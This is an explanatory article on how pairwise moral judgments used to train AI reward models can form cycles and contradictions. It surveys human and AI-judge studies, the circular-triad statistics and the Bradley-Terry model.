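# Cycles and contradictions in pairwise moral judgments, and how they are repaired

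## Pairwise moral labels and how they can contradict each other

A pairwise moral judgment is a judgment about which of two things is morally better or worse. The two things may be acts, such as breaking a promise and telling a lie, or two replies that an AI system has written to the same request. Statisticians and psychologists have long collected such comparisons of tastes, smells and colours, among other things. AI developers now collect them in very large numbers, including on moral questions, to train language models.

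Pairwise moral judgments can contradict each other. One person may judge A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. This is called a cycle, and no ranking of the three options agrees with all three judgments. Developers who want a ranking, or a score for each option, then have to repair the judgments by averaging, deleting, changing or re-collecting some of them.

Researchers disagree about what a repair removes. Some treat contradictions as measurement noise, and others treat them as mistakes that a careful rater would want to correct. A third view is that some contradictions accurately reflect a moral conflict, within one person or between people, in which case a repair deletes accurate information.

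### What a pairwise label records

A pairwise label records which of two options a rater, either a person or an AI model, chose as better or less harmful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method that uses such labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes the minimum entry in a training dataset as a prompt, two responses and a mark for the preferred one.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered labels about harm. Crowdworkers held conversations with a language model and tried to provoke harmful behaviour, for example by asking for help in planning a bank robbery. At each step the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic did not define harm and let the workers interpret the word "as they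 see fit". One worker could therefore pick the reply with the more usable instructions while another picked the reply with the cruder language, and both would have done the task correctly.

Other datasets record which of two acts people judged worse. *Scruples* (2020), a collection of ethical judgments on anecdotes posted on Reddit, includes pairs of briefly described acts from which annotators picked the less ethical one. For one pair, all five annotators judged "not escorting my sister home" less ethical than "getting upset with customer service". Annotators disagreed about another pair, in which one act was "being hurt that my friend had an abortion". If a dataset keeps only the act chosen from each pair, its entries don't show whether annotators agreed. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, an AI system that learned from these comparisons with the labels reversed, so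 that it picked the more acceptable act.

The usual reasons for asking people to compare pairs come from the statistics of tasting experiments. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, points out that the quality being judged often has no natural scale, and that people make subjective judgments more easily when they consider only a few items at a time. Both reasons apply to morality. Hardly anyone can put a number on how wrong a lie is, but most people can say whether it is worse than some other act.

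Training takes many labels because the developer wants to judge replies that no rater has seen. The developer first trains a reward model, which learns from the labels to score any reply, and then trains the AI system to write replies that score well. Each label records one choice between two texts. Bai and colleagues found that the accuracy of their reward models rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels, with some irregularities, so each doubling of the data gave about the same gain. Anthropic's set has 42,000 comparisons for harmlessness and 44,000 for helpfulness, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Newer sets are far larger. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses SynPref-40M, which has some 40 million pairs, and notes that human preferences are often intransitive.

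Many of these tasks are forced choices, in which the rater cannot answer "equal" or "undecided". An indifferent rater and an ambivalent rater can therefore give the same label. A rater is indifferent when nothing favours either option, as with two replies that differ only in punctuation, and ambivalent when strong considerations favour each, as when loyalty to a friend conflicts with honesty to everyone else. Either rater may choose differently if asked again.

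Pooling raters can similarly hide disagreement between them. Sankaran, Derechin and Christakis (2021), in *CurmElo*, had people compare made-up words in pairs to find words that the population liked about equally. They warned that some people may strongly like a word in the middle of the ranking while others strongly dislike it. In an older example from Bradley, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled totals for the three diets were 8, 12 and 10 out of 20, close to what two indifferent judges would have given.

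### Four kinds of contradiction

Pairwise labels on moral questions can contradict each other in four ways. One rater's answers about three options can be inconsistent, a group's majority judgments can conflict with each other, two answers to the same pair can differ, and a comparison can conflict with a separate yes/no verdict.

One rater's answers are transitive if, whenever the rater puts A over B and B over C, the rater also puts A over C. A cycle breaks this requirement, and can arise when the rater decides each comparison on a different ground. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) reports an experiment that used cycles deliberately built this way from replies rated separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, so that A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. A person who thinks of honesty in one comparison and of kindness in the next can produce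 a cycle without noticing. Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* repeats the explanations given by Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, the British statisticians who published the standard way to count cycles in 1940. The items may differ by less than the judge can detect, the quality may not fit on a single scale, or several effects may be at work at once. Much of the present dispute over moral labels is about which of these explanations applies.

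A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when no member's preferences do. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses a classic example from the French mathematician Condorcet. A third of the population ranks three replies in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 3, 1, and the last third in the order 3, 1, 2. Two thirds then prefer reply 1 to reply 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No reward model can represent these majorities with numerical scores, because reply 1 would have to score higher than itself. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training labels pooled from many people may therefore be intransitive even if each person's labels are transitive.

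A rater may also reverse an answer when the same pair is repeated or when the two options swap positions. AI judges are known to do the latter. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which tested AI models for intransitive choices, varied the order of the options to offset this. Reversals and cycles are separate faults. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) show this in *Can LLMs Rank?* with two imaginary judges. One draws a new random ranking for each run and answers every comparison from it, so no run contains a cycle, but its answers differ between runs. The other gives the same answers in every run, including the same cycles. Repeating the comparisons in another run would reveal the first judge's fault but not the second's.

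The remaining kind of contradiction is between a pairwise label and yes/no labels on the same items. *MoralBench* (2024), a test of moral judgment for AI models, has items to judge singly and items to compare, with average human scores for each. Two of the scenes that are hard to judge singly are a man who secretly votes against his wife in a local beauty pageant, which scores 2.2, and a father who requires his son to become an airline pilot like him, which scores 2.1. With scores this close, a rater could easily call the father's act wrong and the husband's not wrong, then pick the husband's as worse. This kind of contradiction requires different yes/no verdicts, so a rater who calls both acts wrong can pick either as worse without contradiction.

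### One set of counts, several explanations

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether to report a friend's tax fraud. Reply X urges honesty, reply Y stresses loyalty, and reply Z lays out both sides without a verdict. Ten raters compare the replies in pairs. Seven choose X over Y, seven choose Y over Z, and six choose Z over X, so the majorities form a cycle.

Three groups of consistent raters would give exactly these counts. Four raters want a definite answer and put honesty first, so they rank the replies X, Y, Z. Three think an assistant should leave the decision to the user, but prefer that it lean towards honesty rather than loyalty, so they rank them Z, X, Y. The other three put friendship first and like a reply that urges reporting least, so they rank them Y, Z, X.

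| Order | Raters | X over Y | Y over Z | Z over X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Z, X, Y | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Y, Z, X | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

If all ten raters are consistent, no other camps are possible. A rater with a transitive order can agree with at most two of the three majority verdicts, so ten such raters can cast at most 20 votes for them. The votes of 7, 7 and 6 add up to exactly 20, so each rater must agree with exactly two. With one more vote for Z over X, at least one rater's answers would have to form a cycle.

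One ambivalent rater who goes through the three comparisons ten times could produce the same table. She gives the most weight to honesty in four rounds, to her reluctance to decide for others in three, and to friendship in three, and she is consistent within each round. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober's *Transitivity of Preferences* gives an everyday example of the same pattern. A student repeatedly offers a professor two meeting places, and she picks one. She picks the alumni center over the library in 20 of 30 cases, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 of 30. When the student doubts her rationality, she explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and that she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays.

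The professor's choices and the counts on the tax question both violate weak stochastic transitivity, a condition psychologists often use as a test of transitivity. It requires that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also choose A over C at least half the time. In the tax example, the raters choose X over Z only 4 times in 10. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that a violation does not show that anyone's preferences are intransitive, since the professor had a transitive ranking at every moment. They use a mixture model, a kind of random utility model, in which each choice follows some transitive ranking but the ranking may change from choice to choice.

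The mixture model can also fail on data that look orderly. A second professor in the story chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. Her choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them. At least 80% of the rankings in the mixture would have to place A over B and B over C, and therefore A over C, yet she chooses A over C only 70% of the time. If P(A,B) is the share of choices of A over B, a mixture requires P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1. Her choices give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, while the tax example gives 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1, the most a mixture allows.

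If the ambivalent rater's ranking changes at random from question to question, in the proportions 4, 3 and 3, she answers a given round in the majority's cycle with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, about 29%, and in the opposite cycle with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4, about 4%. About a third of her rounds would then contain a cycle, even though each choice followed a ranking.

Indifference could also produce this cycle. If ten raters chose at random on each of the three pairs, the majorities would form a cycle about 11% of the time, and a cycle at least as lopsided as 7, 7 and 6 about 5% of the time. We can't tell from the three totals alone whether the raters are split into camps or ambivalent, and chance remains a possible but less likely explanation.

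### Why one cycle is weak evidence

The same caution applies to a cycle in one rater's answers. Suppose the rater has a true order, A over B over C, and follows it with probability p on each of the three pairs, independently. The cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" takes two answers with the order and one against it, which has probability p²(1−p). The opposite cycle takes one answer with the order and two against it, with probability p(1−p)². The sum is

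p²(1−p) + p(1−p)² = p(1−p).

Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) show in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* that if the better item wins each comparison with probability p, a triple forms a cycle with probability p(1 − p). A rater who is right 90% of the time therefore produces a cycle on 9% of triples. The rate is 24% at p = 0.6 and 25% for coin flips, so it is nearly the same for a rater with a weak sense of the order as for one with none. Even a careful rater who compares six replies in all pairs, which makes 20 triples, can be expected to produce one or two cycles.

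Using the same p for every pair is crude, because the top and bottom options are usually easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. If the rater orders each neighbouring pair correctly 60% of the time and the top and bottom options correctly 80% of the time, the chance of a cycle is 0.36 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.8, or 20%.

Kendall and Babington Smith used the number of cycles over three options, which they named circular triads, to judge a whole set of comparisons. If a rater compares n options in all pairs and option i wins wᵢ times, the number of circular triads is

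d = n(n−1)(2n−1)/12 − ½ Σ wᵢ².

The formula works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one option that beats the other two. An option with w wins beats both others in w(w−1)/2 triples, so summing this over all options and subtracting it from the total number of triples leaves the number of cyclic triples. The expression above simplifies this calculation. Longer cycles don't need to be counted separately because, as Chatterjee and Bhattacharya note, any cycle in a complete set of comparisons contains a cycle of three.

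A rater who flips a coin for each pair will produce cycles in a quarter of all triples on average, since three pairs can be answered in eight equally likely ways and two of the eight are cycles. Kendall and Babington Smith's example was a dog that chose between six foods, two at a time. *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, a help page for the statistical software R, reproduces the data: meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese two each, and apple one. The squares of these win counts sum to 45, so the number of cyclic triples is d = 27.5 − 45/2 = 5, a quarter of the 20 triples. The usual summary figure is the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus d over its largest possible value. For six items that maximum is 8, so the dog's coefficient is 0.375. A comment on the help page describes this as moderate consistency, but a dog that chose at random would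 get the same coefficient on average.

Cycles are a weaker test for random answers when there are few options. A rater who flips a coin for each pair avoids a cycle 75% of the time with three options and about 12% of the time with five. In Iida's table of significance levels, no number of circular triads among three, four or five items, not even zero, is low enough to rule out random answers at the 5% level.

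The number of cycles also depends heavily on which pair a stray answer affects. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of someone who ranks the numbers from 0 to 101 from largest to smallest, with one exception. If the exception is that 0 beats 2, there is one cycle. If 0 beats 101, there are a hundred. If 0 beats 1, there are none, because the two neighbours simply swap places in the ranking, so a search for cycles can't find every error. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found in simulations that the Kendall–Smith test has limited power to detect that no single scale fits the data, and attributes this to the test's reliance on triples.

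Published cycle rates also depend on which triples are counted. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, excludes triples as untestable when one option wins both of its comparisons, because the answer to the remaining pair cannot create a cycle. Other counts start from a chain, A over B and B over C, and measure how often A over C does not follow. A rater who flips a coin has cycles on 25% of all triples but 50% of chains. For the rater who is right 90% of the time, the rates are 9% and about 23%.

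Many training sets cannot reveal a cycle because they don't compare three replies to the same prompt in all three pairs. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) counts 115,396 pairs over 115,092 prompts in Anthropic's data, or about one pair per prompt, so the lack of cycles there doesn't show that the raters were consistent. PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of safety comparisons, has 26,874 pairs over 6,975 prompts, nearly four per prompt, so cycles are possible wherever three pairs form a triangle. UltraFeedback has more than five pairs per prompt, but *RLHF Workflow* forms them from scores that the AI model GPT-4 gave to each reply, and pairs derived from scores cannot form a cycle.

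## How often moral comparisons contradict each other

Most training sets have too few comparisons per prompt to reveal a cycle, so measurements of contradictions come mainly from small experiments designed to find them. In these experiments, people's moral choices rarely conflict with transitive rankings, but the same people often answer differently when asked a hard question again. AI models also contradict themselves, sometimes because the order of two options has changed.

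### Cycles in people's moral choices

Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, tested whether 28 people chose transitively between moral principles. The principles come from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong by several separate concerns, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. In tests of this kind, people see two scenes that violate different principles and pick the morally worse one.

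The researchers fitted three models to each person's choices. The weak utility model assumes that the person has one fixed ranking of the principles and follows it at least half the time on every pair. It counts answers that go against the ranking as errors. This requirement is the same as weak stochastic transitivity.

A stricter model also assumes one fixed ranking but allows far fewer errors. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) later applied the same three kinds of model to AI systems in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Their version of the stricter model required at least 90% of the choices on every pair to follow the ranking.

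The professor example illustrated the general random utility model, which is a mixture of rankings. The model treats variation in a person's answers as uncertainty about which principle matters more.

The choices of all 28 people were consistent with both the weak utility model and the mixture. The strict model did poorly, so these people were not following a firm ranking with only occasional slips. The mixture scored best in Bayesian model selection, which rates a model by how probable it makes the observed answers, averaged over all the choice probabilities the model allows. A model that allows fewer combinations of choice probabilities therefore scores higher when the answers fall within its limits. With three options, the weak utility model allows three quarters of all possible combinations, and a mixture allows two thirds.

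The researchers concluded that people differ greatly from one another in their moral rankings, and that each person is also uncertain about her own.

A score of 28 out of 28 is stronger evidence if each person judged each pair many times, because with few repetitions a real cycle can look like noise. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each, and judges every pair 20 times. The three observed majorities will form the cycle in only about 43% of such experiments. A test that required each majority to be significant at the 5% level, which takes at least 15 choices out of 20, would detect the cycle in about one experiment in 500. If the person made each of the three choices 80% of the time, the test would detect the cycle in about half. A finding that choices are consistent with transitivity is therefore much better evidence against strong cycles than against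 weak ones.

### A dilemma with countable stakes

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) tested consistency on a much larger sample, though with one dilemma instead of a range of principles. The study asked 1,745 people how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. The country can fight only soldiers, or it can also bomb civilians, which makes the enemy surrender sooner and saves more soldiers than it kills civilians. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers are at risk and each civilian death saves two of them, so the options range from 6 million soldiers and no civilians dead to no soldiers and 3 million civilians dead.

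Each person judged 21 scenarios that differed in the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved per civilian. The researchers then checked the answers for consistency using a test from economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A person violates GARP if some of her choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she finds one outcome better than another, but another of her choices shows the opposite.

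Two choices can be enough to produce a contradiction. Suppose that in one war a person can spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, or spare no civilians and save 6 million soldiers, and she judges the first option right. In another war she can spare 1 million civilians and save 4 million soldiers, or spare no civilians and save 5 million soldiers, and she judges the second option right. Assume that saving more soldiers is better when the number of civilians spared is the same. Her first choice then ranks "1 million civilians, 3 million soldiers" above "no civilians, 6 million soldiers", and therefore above "no civilians, 5 million soldiers". Her second choice ranks "no civilians, 5 million soldiers" above "1 million civilians, 4 million soldiers", and therefore above "1 million civilians, 3 million soldiers". The two choices rank the same pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

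Between 71% and 78% of people, depending on the version of the story, never broke the rule in 21 scenarios. Among simulated people who answered at random, about 1% or fewer never broke it, and the median number of violations was 61. Simulated people whose answers tracked the stakes as closely as the average participant's, but were otherwise random, did hardly better. Among simulated people who were perfectly consistent except for one random slip, only about 39% had no violations, so most of the real participants seem to have answered without a single careless mistake.

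Participants who always spared every civilian or always saved every soldier satisfied the rule automatically. Among those who chose a compromise at least once, 58% to 64% had no violations, which is lower than the overall figure but still far above chance.

The war dilemma makes consistency easy because both stakes are numbers of lives, so a person needs only a rough sense of how many soldiers one civilian is worth. A lie and a betrayal have no such common unit. Participants could also choose a compromise between the two extremes in 15 of the scenarios. Of all participants, 71% did so in at least one version of the story, and they chose a compromise 58% of the time when one was available. If the study had offered only two options, the same people would have had to choose one of the extremes.

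The study also shows that a missing detail can make consistent answers look contradictory. Each person judged the 21 scenarios twice, once with civilians who opposed the war and conscripted soldiers, and once with either civilians who supported the war or soldiers who had volunteered. Seventy-eight percent gave different answers in the two versions, usually shifting the harm towards the group that had consented to the war. Most people were consistent within each version. A dataset that recorded the numbers of deaths but not who had consented to the war would contain conflicting answers from most participants.

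### Reversals when the same question returns

Transitivity tests combine all of a person's answers. A simpler measure is how often someone changes their answer when asked the same question again.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of people who depended on them and, in the first of two studies, how much they drank and what crimes they had committed. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers intended three of these pairs to have an obvious answer and three to divide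 opinion.

Stability is the share of repetitions on which a person picked the patient that she picked more often overall. A person who never changes her answer scores 100%, and one who splits evenly scores 50%. In the larger study, which had 52 usable participants, average stability was at least 99% on each obvious pair and between 86% and 88% on each disputed pair. In the smaller study, with 19, only one pair divided the participants, and average stability on it was 90%. In the paper's summary, instability on disputed pairs is around 10 to 18%, slightly more than these averages imply. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer to each of the six pairs every time.

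At 86% stability, a person chooses one patient in a disputed pair 86% of the time and the other 14%, so two of her answers taken at random will differ in 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%, of cases. The average rate of conflict in the study is lower because people varied widely, with some never changing their answer and others split almost evenly. Based on the reported means and spreads, two answers from the same person to the same disputed pair would conflict about one time in five.

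Carelessness does not seem to explain this. Participants took longer when they went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one of the disputed pairs). In the larger study, a window asked them to confirm each choice, and they changed it in under 2% of trials on any repeated pair. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used these weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. Answers on disputed pairs were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in scores. However, close scores can reflect either indifference between the patients or ambivalence about them.

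To test how much this variation would matter to an AI system that learned from these answers, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session of each person's answers and had the models predict choices for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement came from the small amount of training data, since even models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules without error agreed on only 88% to 89%. Models of different people agreed on 73% to 75%, even though each was trained on all of a person's sessions. An AI system trained on a person's answers from one day could therefore disagree with one trained on her answers from another day nearly as often as with one trained on a stranger's answers.

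People reverse themselves at similar rates on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to cause one death to prevent several. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, asked 241 people about six such dilemmas on three occasions, about a week apart. They answered on a seven-point scale with "neither" in the middle, and Rehren counted a reversal whenever an answer moved from one side of the middle to the other. On average across the dilemmas, 14% of people reversed between the first and second occasions, and 12% between the second and third. About 6% changed their minds about a surgeon killing a patient to use the organs for five others. The highest rate, 20%, was for diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Boerstler and colleagues report a range of 8 to 20% from a later article on sacrificial dilemmas by Rehren and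 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2023).

These figures leave out anyone who moved from "neither" to one side, and some of those people would probably have reversed their answers if they had been forced to choose each time. The difficulty of the dilemmas does not explain the rates. Rehren reanalysed another team's data on a standard moral questionnaire made up of plain statements, for example that it is wrong to hurt a defenceless animal. Depending on the type of statement, 13% to 20% of 127 people reversed their answers over two and a half years, and 10% to 15% did so over the following year.

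A person may have good reason to change her answer, such as a persuasive argument she has heard. Rehren argued that this kind of change should last, but found that most reversals looked more like wavering. People who had reversed between the first and second occasions had over seven times the odds of reversing again between the second and third, which returned them to their original side. Reversals were also no more common among people who scored high on a test of willingness to reconsider their beliefs.

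Neither study counted cycles, but reversals at these rates would produce some. By the p(1 − p) rule, a rater who had a fixed order but departed from it on 14% of answers would give cyclic answers on about 12% of triples.

### When a different form of question reverses the verdict

A verdict can also change with the form of the question. In *Moral preference reversals* (2024), Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 people in total. They compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save only a few. When people rated each act separately, they rated the direct killing as worse. When they saw both acts together, they judged the indirect killing to be worse. This reversal occurred whether different people did the two tasks or the same people did both.

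The researchers found another reversal with a matching task, in which people supply a value that would make two options equal. Compared with a straight choice or a rating, this task more often produced answers implying that the direct killing was morally better. Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct a moral judgment in the moment, in response to the context and the task. Guzmán and colleagues also propose that people build a temporary ranking for the situation at hand. Their results suggest that this ranking stays coherent as long as the question keeps the same form, while Landy and colleagues show that changing the form can produce a different ranking.

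In AI training, conflicts between pairwise labels and separate verdicts are therefore the hardest of the four kinds of contradiction to blame on careless raters. A developer who asks people to compare two replies and also rate each one for harm may find conflicts even if every rater would give the same answers again. Adding raters would not remove these conflicts, because the two tasks lead people to weigh the same facts differently.

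### AI models as raters

AI models now supply many pairwise labels, and Wasson and colleagues tested whether five models rank moral wrongs consistently. They used one-sentence scenes that each violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one scene, a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike (fairness), and in another, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care). For each of the 21 possible pairs, the model answered with a number to show which scene was morally worse. The researchers used six groups of scenes, from the most severe to the least, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of comparisons per model and 60 in all.

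A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the model's answer. One query therefore gives the exact probability of each choice, which a study of people has to estimate from repeated answers.

The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets fitted the three models of choice, from the results that Wasson and colleagues list.

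| Model | One order (at least 50% on each pair) | One order, decisively (at least 90%) | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers fit a single ranking of the seven principles, so the models are plainly not answering at random. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to answer 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%) form a ranking, so random answers would fit one about once in 400 sets. The test is also strict, because one cycle among the 35 triples in a set is enough to fail it. Wasson and colleagues list every cyclic triple, for a total of 39 out of 2,100, and 15 of the 24 sets that failed had only one. Cycles therefore appear in 40% of the sets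 but make up just under 2% of the triples.

The models passed the mixture test in far fewer sets than they passed the single-order test, while all 28 people passed both tests. As with the second professor, a set can fit one order and still fail the mixture test if the model is almost certain that A ranks over B and B over C but much less sure that A ranks over C.

The contrast with people is less sharp than it looks, however, because a person's choice shares are estimated from a limited number of answers, and a statistical test allows for sampling error. The models' probabilities are exact, so even a small departure from what a mixture allows counts as a failure, though a person with the same underlying probabilities might well have passed.

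Presentation order had a larger effect. Each model gave two sets for each group of scenes, one in the original order and one with the positions swapped, for a total of 30 matched pairs. Swapping positions changed the ranking or the list of cyclic triples in 26 of the 30 pairs, and in 8 it changed whether the answers fitted a single ranking. Of the four unchanged pairs, three came from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek. Some of the changes were minor. On the most severe scenes, for example, GPT-5.2 only exchanged authority and sanctity, which were next to each other in its ranking.

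Other rankings changed drastically when the scenes in each pair swapped numbers. For the fifth group of scenes, Gemini originally ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. After the swap, its ranking was reversed except for one neighbouring pair, which means it chose the same number both times in 20 of the 21 pairs. Yet both sets of choices passed the test for a single order. A model that always answered "1" would also pass if the principles came in a fixed order from pair to pair, because its choices would follow that order. Passing the test therefore does not show that a model ranked anything by its moral content. Wasson and colleagues likewise call transitivity necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values.

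The researchers acknowledge limits to these results. They turned off the models' reasoning because they could not extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned, and models that reason before answering may be more consistent. They also used human severity ratings without checking whether the models agreed with them. In each group of scenes, people rated the physical-care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation, so a model that ranked physical care first may have been responding to the severity of the act rather than the principle.

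### How averaging can create an order

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets into one, as many evaluations do. The averaged judgments of four of the five models fitted both a single order and a mixture of orders, and the four rankings nearly agreed, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's judgments fitted a mixture after averaging, though none of its 12 separate sets had.

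Averaged choices can be transitive even when each set of choices being averaged contains a cycle. For example, a rater might compare three acts in two sets of choices. In the first set, the rater picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%, which is a cycle. In the second, the rater picks B over A 60% of the time, C over B 55% and A over C 90%, a cycle in the opposite direction. The averages are 65% for A over B, 52.5% for B over C and 65% for A over C, which fit the order A, B, C.

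Averaging can also destroy an order, so a pooled result can mislead in either direction on the single-order test. On the mixture test, pooling can turn failure into success but never the reverse. If two sets each fit a mixture of rankings, their average fits the combined mixture.

The averaged rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok match none of the rankings from their individual sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but its averaged ranking is the one it gave on the fourth group of scenes in both presentation orders. That is only two sets out of 12, so the average is still a poor guide to what GPT-5.2 would choose on a new comparison.

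The same problem may affect studies of people. Wasson and colleagues list *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* among the studies that pool answers across items or conditions. A person cannot usefully answer the same question dozens of times in a row, so experimenters often vary the scenes and treat the answers as repetitions. If a person's ranking depends on the scene, pooling can hide cycles within particular scenes and make the combined answers easier to fit with a mixture. This could partly explain the result for the 28 people, to an extent that depends on the number of repetitions per scene.

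### AI judges on general preference data

Outside moral questions, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* measured how often two Llama 3 models formed cycles when they judged pairs of replies from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model with 8 billion parameters gave intransitive answers in 10.8% of samples, and the one with 70 billion did so in 7.6%. When the models judged only how well the replies followed instructions, the figures fell to 8.5% and 6.0%.

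A judge with one fixed ranking could produce rates like these by sometimes making mistakes. If the percentages count all triples, the judge would have to err on about 12% and 8% of comparisons. If they count only chains of two wins, where A beats B and B beats C, error rates of about 4% and 3% would be enough.

The same work points to a source of unstable labels other than cycles. The researchers gave AI judges pairs of replies that followed their instructions equally well. The judges could declare a tie, but did so in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. When they scored the replies one at a time, they gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the losing reply of a pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its factual content. The judges switched their choice to the rewritten reply about 35% of the time, while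 judgments based on separate scores changed only about 9% of the time. A judge swayed by tone can produce a cycle if the replies in a triple differ in tone.

None of these studies counted cycles in labels collected to train AI systems to avoid harm, and their rates don't carry over to such labels. Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons have about one pair per prompt, so they contain almost no triples that could form a cycle. In other datasets, the cycle rate would depend heavily on the share of close calls. In the larger kidney study, people's choices were at least 99% stable on the obvious pairs and about 87% stable on the disputed ones. A rater with a fixed order who erred on 1% of comparisons would form a cycle on about 1% of triples, and one who erred on 13% would do so on about 11%. A harmlessness dataset that mostly pairs clear refusals with clear instructions for a crime could therefore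 look almost perfectly consistent, even if its raters often contradicted themselves on the few comparisons where moral considerations conflict.

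## The view that contradictions are noise: fitting one scale

Statisticians usually treat contradictory comparisons as random slips and average them out. This approach assumes that every option has a value on a single scale that raters at least roughly share. A rater perceives each option's value with some error, so she sometimes picks the worse of two options, most often when their values are close. With enough comparisons, the correct answers outnumber the slips, and nobody has to identify the individual errors.

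Some of the evidence on people's moral choices fits this view well. In the kidney experiments of Boerstler and colleagues, answers on disputed pairs were less stable when the two patients' priority scores were closer, and most of the reversals that Rehren recorded looked like wavering. If such errors are independent, they cancel out quickly as raters are added. When each rater picks the better of two options only 60% of the time, the majority of 101 raters picks it about 98% of the time.

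A common scale also lets labels on some pairs predict labels on others. If raters usually put A over B and B over C, they would probably put A over C too, even if few of them have compared those two. AI developers rely on this when they train reward models.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a precise version of the argument. Suppose a rater's valuation of each option is its average value plus an error, and the errors for all options are independent draws from the same distribution. Given unlimited labels, the standard method of fitting scores then ranks the options by their average values. This holds for normal, uniform and almost any other reasonable error distribution. But because every option must have the same error distribution, the result doesn't cover cases where valuations of a divisive reply vary more than valuations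 of a bland one.

Even frequent majority cycles are compatible with a common scale. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* models each response as having one underlying value, and each rater as drawing a random ranking that tends to put higher values first. With a fixed number of raters, at least three, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The raters all share one set of values, so these cycles come from chance, though the paper presents the result as a limit on what reward models can represent. If the responses' values differ and the number of responses stays fixed, the cycles disappear as more raters vote.

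### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to fit a scale is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option i a score sᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

P(i,j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the predictions. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the higher option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Reward models usually use the same formula, with a neural network computing the score from the text of the prompt and reply.

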